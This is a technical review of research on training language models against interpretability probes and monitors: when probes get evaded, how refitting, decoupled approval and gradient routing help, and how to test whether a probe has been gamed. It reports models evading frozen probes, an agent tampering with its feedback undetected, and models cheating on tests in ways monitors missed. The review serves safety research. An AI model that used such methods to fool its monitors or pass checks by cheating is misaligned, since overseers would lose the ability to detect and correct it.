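*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) isolates the effect of wrong labels by comparing training with and without them. The model answered each problem several times, and training treated its most common answer as correct. Performance improved and then fell sharply. Before the fall, the labels had become steadily less accurate, because each wrong majority made the same wrong answer more likely next time. When the researchers left out the wrong labels, training remained stable. They needed the correct answers to identify those labels, so the comparison helps explain the fall but doesn't provide a way to train without true labels.

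The image judge that Chen and Pan refreshed on its own answers failed in a similar way, with each refresh restoring less of its agreement with an outside panel. Refitting helps against exploitation only to the extent that it brings in correct information from outside the loop. For the flow model's critic, that information covered every kind of answer the model produced, while for the harmfulness probes it covered only old answers, which was enough to track shifting activations but not to flag broken text.

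### A critic that always reads the same features

Even a critic with true labels can become too closely adapted to its generator. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trained an image generator to produce in one step what a larger process normally produces in many. The critic learns throughout the run to tell real pictures from generated ones, so its labels are always correct. It takes as input the features of a frozen image network, mixed in random proportions drawn at the start. The mixing is meant to stop the critic from relying on a few dominant features.

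With a fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly declined. The critic still separated real from generated images by a margin of about 5 logits. When the researchers swapped in a new random mixing without retraining the critic, the margin dropped to about 0. That drop alone is weak evidence about the generator, since a critic fitted to one mixing would probably fail on another.

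The researchers also fitted new linear classifiers to the mixed features and found that these could recognise generated pictures less easily through the mixing used in training than through a new one. The generator had evidently corrected more of the flaws that the training mixing exposed than of the others. In a simplified model, the error in a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of how strongly the mixing transmits that direction, so a direction transmitted at a fifth of the strength of another is corrected 25 times more slowly.

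The remedy is to draw a new mixing every 5,000 steps while keeping the generator, the critic's learned weights and the optimiser's state. The critic's margin drops to around zero after each change, then recovers as the critic adapts. New mixings improved the best FID, which measures quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), from 14.54 to 12.08. A stronger penalty on the critic's sensitivity to small changes in the picture brought it to 11.03. Altering the critic's training pictures, a standard remedy for overfitting, only reached 14.38. Intervals of 2,000 and 10,000 steps worked about as well as 5,000.

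Changing what a critic reads is different from resetting its weights. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on removing demographic information, periodically restarting the adversary did not beat the other methods, but the adversary read the same representation after each restart. A developer could give a probe a new random mixture of layers or features at each refit. But Li and colleagues tested their method only on images, and they aimed to produce better pictures, not to keep a probe reliable.

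### Could refitting leave nothing to probe?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supports research on training with model internals but worries more about refitted probes than frozen ones. A model can evade a frozen probe with a small change that leaves the property readable elsewhere in its activations, so a new probe will probably work after training. Refitting makes such small changes insufficient, and a model that keeps adapting to each new probe may end up with activations that no probe can read. Developers would then lose a way of checking it. Nanda also expects refitting to make the training more effective, so there is a trade-off. He presents these views as guesses that need testing.

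Refitting may change the model's behaviour or make the property harder for the probe to detect, depending on how much each would hurt the model's performance. If losing the ability to distinguish harmful from harmless text makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, training will tend to preserve that ability. This effect would be weaker for a property that is rarely needed for other tasks.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* answers the concern with measurements. After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes at every layer and reported the best AUC on labelled answers they had held out:

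| Model and training detector | Before training | Frozen | Continued | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama, linear probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Refitting hardly changed these figures. New probes could also still detect dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. The researchers conclude that training on internals need not undermine later checks. They present this as evidence against a blanket ban on the practice, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called "the most forbidden technique". They also agree with Nanda that the risks need more study.

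The evidence is good for short runs, but Nanda's concern is about sustained pressure, and these runs lasted 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. With restarted probes, some later layers became harder to read, an early hint of a drawback that the table doesn't show because it includes only the best layer. An earlier version of the work, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reported that new probes still worked at every layer.

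A high AUC may also partly reflect vocabulary. In one harmless recipe from a trained model, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a classifier based only on which words a prompt contained separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.84. If words alone separate the labelled answers similarly well, a model could lose much of its internal representation of harm before a new probe's AUC fell far below the values in the table.

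In Elazar and Goldberg's networks, training against a scorer that kept learning removed some of the information about race, so this kind of training can make information harder to read. But their loss directly rewarded the network for making race unpredictable. The harmfulness penalty rewards the model for answers that look harmless, and the model can get that reward by writing harmless answers, so readability should decline more slowly, if at all.

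## Keeping reward updates out of the part the probe reads

Refitting lets a probe follow the activations as training changes them. Another approach uses a different training signal for the part of the model that the probe reads, so that the reward doesn't change those activations. The idea came from a dispute over whether developers should train on interpretability tools.

### The argument against training on a detector

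Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If developers train a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts, training rewards any change that lowers the detector's reading. The reading falls if the model has fewer such thoughts, but it also falls if the thoughts become harder to detect.

Zvi Mowshowitz stated this as a rule in 2025. If a model produces an output X by a method M, and developers use a technique T to analyse M, they should train only on X and never on M or T. He argues that developers need T to detect misbehaviour, and that training on T would teach the model to hide what they most need to see.

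The argument can't be used to predict how much of each change a given run will produce. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, training against a probe nearly eliminated cheating on number puzzles, but in their harmfulness runs, training against a frozen probe mostly produced evasion. The argument also depends on the assumption that the training signal can reach whatever the detector reads, and the main reply is that it may not.

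### Separate training for beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models, unless interpretability tools someday become good enough to detect every thought. But Byrnes argues that the human brain already does something similar without the obvious failure. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to activations inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe would.

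His explanation has four steps:

1. Beliefs and desires are different things. A person can expect an event without wanting it, and want it without expecting it.
2. The brain stores them in different places. Prediction errors train the beliefs, and reward trains the desires.
3. An interpretability system reads the beliefs, and its output helps set the reward.
4. The reward changes the desires but does not directly change the beliefs, so it creates no gradient that would make the beliefs misleading to the system that reads them.

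In Byrnes's simplified model, desires are a linear function of beliefs. Let b be the activations that represent a plan and u the learned weights that give the plan its value, u · b. Suppose b = (1, 1), where the first number means that the plan gets the job done and the second that it deceives the user. With u = (1, 0), the plan has a value of 1. A probe detects the deception and subtracts 3 from the reward, so training moves u to (1, −3) and the plan's value falls to −2. The activations remain (1, 1), so the probe still works. If the penalty also trained b, it could push the second activation towards zero and leave the plan as attractive as before.

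On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. If the beliefs already contain two deceptive plans and only one triggers the probe, reward will make the other more common once the system happens to try it. A plan that only partly evades the probe might also earn some reward, and training could improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers the design more promising than ordinary training, because reward can't directly create an evasive plan that the beliefs don't contain. The design blocks shifts in the activations, but training can still exploit the probe's existing gaps.

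Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, through what a person does or pays attention to. Byrnes suggests that people who find eye contact overwhelming learn to avoid it, which prevents the innate reaction even though they still understand what others feel. One reader proposed that compassion is robust because an accurate model of other people is useful. Byrnes replied that usefulness keeps the model accurate but does not keep it connected to the reward.

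### Drawing the paths to the reward

A causal influence diagram makes these routes easier to compare. It has nodes for an agent's decision, its objective and the variables between them, and arrows showing what affects what. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams to work out what an agent could have an incentive to observe or control, including its own reward mechanism.

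For a probe used as a reward, treat the choice of the model's weights θ as the decision. The weights can affect the reward r along two paths:

- θ → activations → score → r
- θ → text → activations → score → r

The model can get a better score by changing its activations while writing the same text, which is the shorter path, or by writing different text, which is the longer one. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) states that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a directed path in the diagram leads from its decision through that thing to its objective.

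A frozen copy removes the arrow from θ to the activations, so θ can affect the score only through the text. Byrnes's design splits θ into belief weights and desire weights and lets the reward update only the desire weights. Those weights can still affect the score by changing which plan is selected. A stop-gradient removes no arrows. Changes in the activations would still alter the reward, so a policy gradient can reinforce them when they accompany high-scoring text.

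### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes a different separation, between an action that tampers with feedback and the score that action receives. It studies agents that can tamper with their own feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action that inflates a score also receives that score, so training reinforces tampering.

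In decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy π. The agent carries out one of them, a, while a supervisor scores the other, the query k. The update is

θ ← θ + α(δ(s, k) + c)∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)

where α is the step size, s is the current state, δ is the supervisor's true approval of k, and c is the distortion that a causes. Because a and k are independent and the average of ∇_θ log π_θ is zero, c drops out of the average update.

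Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 5 to the next score it receives. The agent does each half the time. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing earns 5. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action the query is about, so the scores average 3.5 for working and 2.5 for pressing, which preserves the difference of 1 in approval.

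Decoupling works only if tampering distorts every score equally. If the button added 5 only to scores for pressing, the averages would be 1 for working and 2.5 for pressing, and training would again favour pressing. A probe's blind spots also distort scores unequally, raising them for some texts and not others. Decoupling could therefore cancel a uniform shift in a probe's scores, but it would not stop a model from exploiting the probe.

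Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving a block. The table shows results for the policy-gradient versions of approval and for ordinary reinforcement learning. The return is the true reward for the task.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
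|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, on true rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector illustrates Yudkowsky's argument. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

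Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval, before decoupling was added. The supervisor's approval already takes later consequences into account, so the agent can optimise each step separately and has no reason to set up future tampering. This demands a lot of the supervisor, who has to judge long-term consequences correctly. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. Each figure is an average over only two runs.

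Tampering can depend on the learning algorithm as well as the objective, which a causal diagram of the objective alone would not show. One version of decoupled approval used Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. Leaving out a correction for how often the system queried each action raised tampering from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues remove unwanted paths from the objective itself. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are one example. Let Z be the delicate part and ā a default action. The agent chooses its action a to maximise

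U(a, Z_ā)

which is the reward it would get if it did a but Z developed as it would have under ā. The agent can still respond to Z, but gains nothing in this calculation from changing it.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the objective assumes that the person stays on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

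To use this method, designers must know which parts of the world are delicate and estimate what would have happened to them under the default action. Over more than one step, designers can't get that estimate from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They can also use an approximation, such as holding Z at its current value.

The delicate part must also be stable, which means that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Users' preferences were not stable in a recommendation system simulated by Farquhar and colleagues, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their objective slowed the drift in preferences with little effect on accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

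The frozen copy fits this framework closely. It scores the updated model's text using activations from the old weights, which removes the incentive to change the live activations. They can still change as a side effect.

Such side effects can be large. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a July 2026 review, describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which language models wrote programs and could see the test that would score them. Training rewarded short programs, so the best strategy was to write the expected answer into the code. The AUC of general deception probes on this task fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even with no probe in the reward. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift.

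### Does a language model have separate beliefs and desires?

Byrnes says that brains store and train beliefs and desires separately, and he calls this a huge difference from language models. A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then usually updates the same weights. This process doesn't reserve some weights for beliefs and others for desires.

The experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that reward can change both a model's beliefs and its preferences. After training, the models described writing the answer into the code as acceptable in 45% to 65% of responses, compared with 10% to 40% before. This could mean that the reward changed what the models represented as honest. But "this is acceptable" is partly a belief about rules and partly a preference, so the result also shows how hard it is to separate the two in a language model.

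Developers could partly separate the probe from the model being trained by applying reward updates only to layers after the one the probe reads. The activations at that layer would then depend only on the text, as they do with a frozen copy, and developers would not need a second model. However, the earlier layers would not learn from the reward, which could limit what the model learns. The model could still find texts that the probe misjudges. Splitting the model into early and late layers also would not guarantee that beliefs are in one part and desires in the other.

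A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing to send rewards from interpretability tools only to "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs". The commenter added that such parameters may not exist, and that developers may not be able to create them without making the model less capable. It is also unclear whether developers would have to build in the separation from the start of training or could find suitable parameters afterwards.

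### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to choose which parts of a network learn from which examples. For an activation a and a mask m, the network computes

m · a + (1 − m) · stopgrad(a)

This always equals a, so the mask doesn't affect the output. The gradient passes back through a as usual if m is 1 and stops there if m is 0. Developers can set m separately for each example and each part of the network.

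In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5 × 5 grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but in some episodes the training system could not observe which one it had reached. The agent had information about which squares were supervised. When they rewarded it for every ending except an observed visit to the ghost, it learned to avoid supervised ghosts and head for nearby unsupervised ones.

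For gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent two expert networks and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent was observed reaching the diamond or the ghost, training updated only the expert for that target and taught the gate to use it. All other episodes updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With 5% supervision, it performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much.

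Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption. Once training on labelled examples has built a feature in one part of the network, that part also helps with similar unlabelled examples, so the network has less need to learn the feature elsewhere. In a language model, they confined learning from the word "California" to a single activation, which also became associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". The grid is a very simple test, though, and the method requires the agent to still behave sensibly after losing one of its experts.

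*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to larger models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen language model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor looks for cheating but does not affect the reward. When the monitor flags an answer, only the adapter that will be deleted is updated, at twice the usual strength. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Extra training on another task uses only the kept adapter, so that the model still works after the other is deleted.

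Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in which the model wrote both a solution and the test that checked it. The monitor could detect only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped doing this but removed a rule from the test in about 26% of answers, which the monitor could not detect. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers before the researchers deleted the adapter and almost never afterwards. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When both adapters learned from every answer, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers after one adapter was deleted.

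Under GRAFT, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the monitor notices, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. In the number puzzles, the model also had little reason to look for other ways to cheat, because the method it knew already earned full reward. This can't explain every result, because models in some simpler tasks kept producing cheats that the monitor missed, and deleting the adapter still reduced those cheats. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak.

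In the largest test, Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of programming attempts, about half of which involved cheating. The researchers labelled a fifth of the cheating attempts. When a prompt later told the model to cheat, the GRAFT version never cheated, while a model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, the models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so GRAFT's advantage was much less clear. Each method had only one training run and 99 test tasks.

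GRAFT can also fail. If the model cheats in every answer, it has no honest answers to learn from. Useful skills may end up in the adapter that developers delete, and what that adapter learns from flagged cheating may not apply to other kinds of cheating.

These experiments did not use probes, and the monitors for reinforcement learning were simple programs. The kept adapter changes activations throughout the model, so a probe could still become less accurate. GRAFT keeps the monitor out of the reward, but it does not create the separate beliefs that Byrnes's proposal needs.

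### Working with gradient descent

Goodfire also wants to control what a model learns from each example, as part of its programme of intentional design. One of its principles is not to fight gradient descent. If the training data reward a concept, training will keep pushing the model to learn it, and blocking one route makes the model more likely to learn it by another.

Goodfire's example is mathematics texts written in the style of a pirate. A developer wants the model to learn the mathematics but not the style. For each feature found by a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire multiplies the feature's activation by the inner product of its direction with the gradient, then averages over the text. This estimates how much training on the text would strengthen or weaken each feature. Some of the affected features have pirate-related labels.

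The obvious next step is to remove those directions from the gradient. If v is a pirate direction of length 1 and g is the gradient, the developer would use

g − (g · v)v

According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the style. The loss is still high whenever the model predicts ordinary English where the text has "arr", so the rest of the gradient keeps training the model to talk like a pirate. The deleted feature in Fel and colleagues' two-layer model came back for the same reason.

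Goodfire says that other algorithms can select what a model learns, and that training has so far not bypassed some of Goodfire's own changes to gradient flow. Its essay doesn't describe these algorithms in enough detail to judge the claim, but it lists gradient routing, concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering among its inspirations.

Concept ablation and preventative steering both alter activations during training and stop doing so afterwards, but they push in opposite directions:

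- concept ablation: h → h − (h · v)v
- preventative steering: h → h + κv

Here v is the direction of the unwanted concept and κ sets the strength of the steering. Ablation prevents the model from using v during training. Steering supplies the concept from outside, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

Suppose that the pirate texts require a style strength of 1 and the model starts at 0.1. If steering adds 0.9, the model already fits the style, so it has nothing more to learn. When the developer removes the steering, the strength returns to 0.1. If steering adds only 0.5, the model learns the missing 0.4 and ends at 0.5 without the steering. With ablation, the model can't use v to produce the style, so training still pushes it to learn the style along other directions. Ablation therefore works better for data that the model can learn without the concept.

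Fel and colleagues' bird classifier recovered the background soon after LEACE had erased it, which shows that a model can recover an erased concept when the concept is useful. LEACE is designed to remove everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept at a layer. Ablating one chosen direction doesn't guarantee that, so the bird classifier would probably have gotten around it at least as easily.

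Ward and colleagues tested preventative steering on their number puzzles. They computed the vector v as the average difference in activations between cheating and non-cheating answers, added it during training and removed it for the test. The model cheated less than one trained ordinarily, but it still cheated, and it solved fewer puzzles than the GRAFT model. The same was true of inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt to encourage the unwanted behaviour during training and then removes it. But when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT, and both beat the other methods.

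## Testing whether a probe has been gamed

After a model is trained against a probe, its score can improve because it behaves better, because its activations have shifted without its behavior improving, or because it has learned to produce text that the probe scores incorrectly. No single test separates these explanations, so developers need to combine several.

### Five tests

The first step is to measure the behaviour itself, because only this directly tests whether training achieved its purpose. The developer gives the trained model new prompts and has people, a checking program or another model grade the answers. The grader should have had no part in training and should not have supplied the probe's labels, since the probe may have learned the grader's mistakes. Reliable grades for deception are often unavailable, which is why developers want a probe.

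Next, the developer can run the old probe on a fixed set of labelled texts that predates the training. Because the texts have not changed, any change in the scores comes from the model's activations, or from the probe's own weights if training could change them. The developer should check the error rates at the old threshold as well as the AUC, because a uniform shift in the scores does not affect the AUC. A good result does not rule out that the model is exploiting the probe. In Chen and Pan's image generators, the frozen judge's AUC on a fixed test set never changed, while its agreement with the outside panel fell sharply on new pictures.

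To find out where an improvement came from, the developer can have the trained model and a frozen copy of the original read the same text. Let s_live be the old probe's score on the trained model's activations and s_frozen its score on the frozen copy's. Let x_old be texts from before training and x_new texts from after it. The average score then changes by

E[s_live(x_new)] − E[s_frozen(x_old)] = (E[s_frozen(x_new)] − E[s_frozen(x_old)]) + E[s_live(x_new) − s_frozen(x_new)]

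The difference between the frozen copy's two averages reflects the change in the texts, and the last term reflects the change in the activations. Suppose a harmfulness probe averages 2 before training and −1.5 afterwards, but the frozen copy gives the new texts an average of 1.6. Of the 3.5-point drop, 0.4 comes from the change in the texts and 3.1 from the change in the activations. If the frozen copy also gave −1.5, the whole drop would come from the texts, and outside grades would be needed to tell whether the texts were really harmless.

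Held-out probes show how broad a change in the activations is. The developer fits them to the original model on separate examples and keeps them out of training. If the training probe loses accuracy and the held-out probes do not, the activations have probably changed in a way that defeats only that probe. If all the probes lose accuracy, the cause could be broad evasion or ordinary drift. A control run on the same data without a probe helps distinguish the two. In the experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, deception probes became much less accurate even though no probe influenced the reward.

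Fresh probes show whether the property is still readable after training, as Elazar and Goldberg's attackers did for race and gender. A fresh probe can succeed even if the behaviour hasn't changed, or fail because it had too few examples. A model that has almost stopped writing toxic text provides few toxic examples, so the developer needs labelled texts from elsewhere. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used such texts and tested its fresh harmfulness probes on 250 held-out examples per class.

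The test examples must also be hard enough. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Their median AUC was 0.99 in a standard evaluation but 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a closely matched clean example. Adding matched clean examples to the data used to fit the probes raised the median from 0.87 to 0.98.

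### Reading the results together

The table assumes that the probe's score improved during training and that the old and fresh probes are tested on the same fixed texts.

| Unwanted behaviour | Old probe | Fresh probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Fails | Succeeds | The activations moved past the old probe, but the property is still readable |
| Unchanged | Succeeds | Succeeds | The model found new texts that the probe misjudges |
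| Unchanged | Fails | Fails | The property has become hard to read, or the fresh probe is too simple or has poor data |
| Reduced | Succeeds | Succeeds | Training worked and the probe is still usable |
| Reduced | Fails | Succeeds | Training worked, but the developer needs to refit the probe |
| Reduced | Fails | Fails | Training worked, but the developer may have lost a way to monitor the model |
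| Either | Ranks well, but misses cases at the old threshold | Succeeds | The scores shifted together, and a new threshold may be enough |

The frozen harmfulness probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* produced the pattern in the top row. These interpretations are only the most likely, and several can apply at once. For example, a model may write somewhat less harmful text and also shift its activations.

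### Held-out and fresh probes in the toxicity study

In October 2025, Wehner and Fritz applied several of these tests to a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training. Each probe read the model's average activations at layer 20 over a response of up to 64 tokens. A separate toxicity classifier, which reads only text, supplied the labels. The researchers kept two probes out of training and fitted two new ones afterwards.

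They used these probes to check the supervised and preference training described earlier. Each type of training had one control run without a probe. The supervised control had no penalty, and in the preference control the text classifier picked the most and least toxic responses. The preference pairs came from responses to 10,000 toxic comments. The last three columns of the table give AUCs.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
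|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, preference training on probes left toxicity easier to detect than preference training on the text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe reads in order to distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. The classifier works only on text, so training on its choices puts less pressure on the model to keep those features.

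The explanation is plausible but untested, and the numbers are noisy. Each row comes from one run, and if 11 of 100 responses are toxic, an AUC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.07. The responses the classifier still labelled toxic after training may also have been borderline cases, which are harder for any probe to classify. The classifier that chose the training pairs in the top row also graded the results, which weakens the comparison of toxicity rates.

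In the supervised runs, the penalty through one probe affected mainly that probe, since the held-out probes' AUC was only 0.010 lower than in the control run. Simple retraining restored detection. Retraining did not help after preference training on the classifier, where the fresh probes did worse than the held-out ones. This could be because there were too few toxic responses to fit them on.

Using ten probes had no clear benefit in supervised training. Cycling through them, one per batch, gave an average toxicity of 35% across four penalty weights, compared with 39% for averaging their scores or choosing one at random. In preference training, ten probes raised the held-out AUC from 0.938 to 0.994. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles of probes are largely unnecessary when developers can retrain a probe afterwards. They also note that their tests can't show whether preference training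 on probes removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the responses.

### Why a failed probe need not mean gaming

A probe can fail because it never measured what its name suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a simple game. A language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

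Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same in all of them, so the probe may track either. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposites. If the probe has an AUC of 0.1 for the true bit in those conversations, it must have an AUC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, since the two AUCs add up to 1.

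Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe fitted on allies averaged an AUC of 0.006 on rivals. An AUC this close to zero means that the probe ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, so the activations still contained information about the bit. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations, but it also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole gain.

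Refitting can create a similar illusion without any training of the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals, then compared a probe fitted under one reference instruction and frozen with probes refitted for each of 14 other instructions. On conversations with rivals, the frozen probe's AUC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, both probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The model's weights and activations were identical in both cases, so the whole difference came from the probes.

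This matters for the fresh-probe test because a developer who refits a truth probe only on examples of honest behaviour could get one that tracks the prescribed answer, and mistake its failure for hidden deception. But frozen probes can do worse than refitted ones. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes frozen from the original game fell as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes, and fitting truth probes on honest and deceptive examples when labelled examples of deception are available.

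The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying. In the main experiments, the prompt also stated the bit, so the successful probe may have read information retained from the prompt. Even when a probe can read the bit, the bit may not affect what the model does. Adding the successful probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. Jayabahu did not test whether the same ambiguity explains probe failures in other studies.

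A lie detector can also miss a false statement because the model does not believe the statement is false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models that researchers had given hidden goals. For one model, the probe missed denials of the goal in a context where training had kept the model's behaviour close to the original model's. Further checks, including one with a different kind of interpretability tool, suggested that the model did not necessarily represent itself as having the goal in that context. When the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe detected the denials with an AUC of 0.93.

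### Eliciting latent knowledge

Jayabahu's game is a small case of an older problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. The AI may represent the theft internally to predict the video, but people can't see the theft by watching it.

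The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a second output that reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for simple cases. At least two reporters would fit those answers perfectly:

- a direct translator, which reports what the AI's internal model contains
- a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video

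They differ only in cases that people can't judge, which are the ones that matter. If the human labels contain mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob". Probes fitted only on Alice's prompts could have learned to track either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. On Bob's prompts, these probes usually tracked the correct answer at middle layers but were less predictable at later layers. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also tended to track the truth at middle layers and reverse at later ones.

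Mallen and colleagues measured success as

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts and the floor from one trained on Bob's labels in his. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, or 75% when the test questions were harder than the ones used for fitting. With the average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87 for hard questions, 75% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79.

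They also tried a method that needs no examples of untruthful answers. It records probe scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flags answers with an unusual pattern of scores. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. Such a detector could help developers who have no labelled examples of deception, although none of these models had been trained against a probe.

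Deciding what a model knows is also difficult. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt, with no incentive to lie, and discards questions on which the model's answers don't agree with the facts. It then uses the remaining questions to test whether a detector can recover that knowledge when the model plays a character who denies it. The paper fits its own probe partly on answers that conflict with the model's instructions, which separates the true answer from the prescribed one, much as Jayabahu's mixed examples do.

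### Control tasks for powerful probes

A fresh probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Nonlinear probes with many weights can do this from almost any detailed description of the input, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to check for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

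On activations from ELMo, an early language model, the results were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer hardly reduced its accuracy and made the result easier to interpret. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

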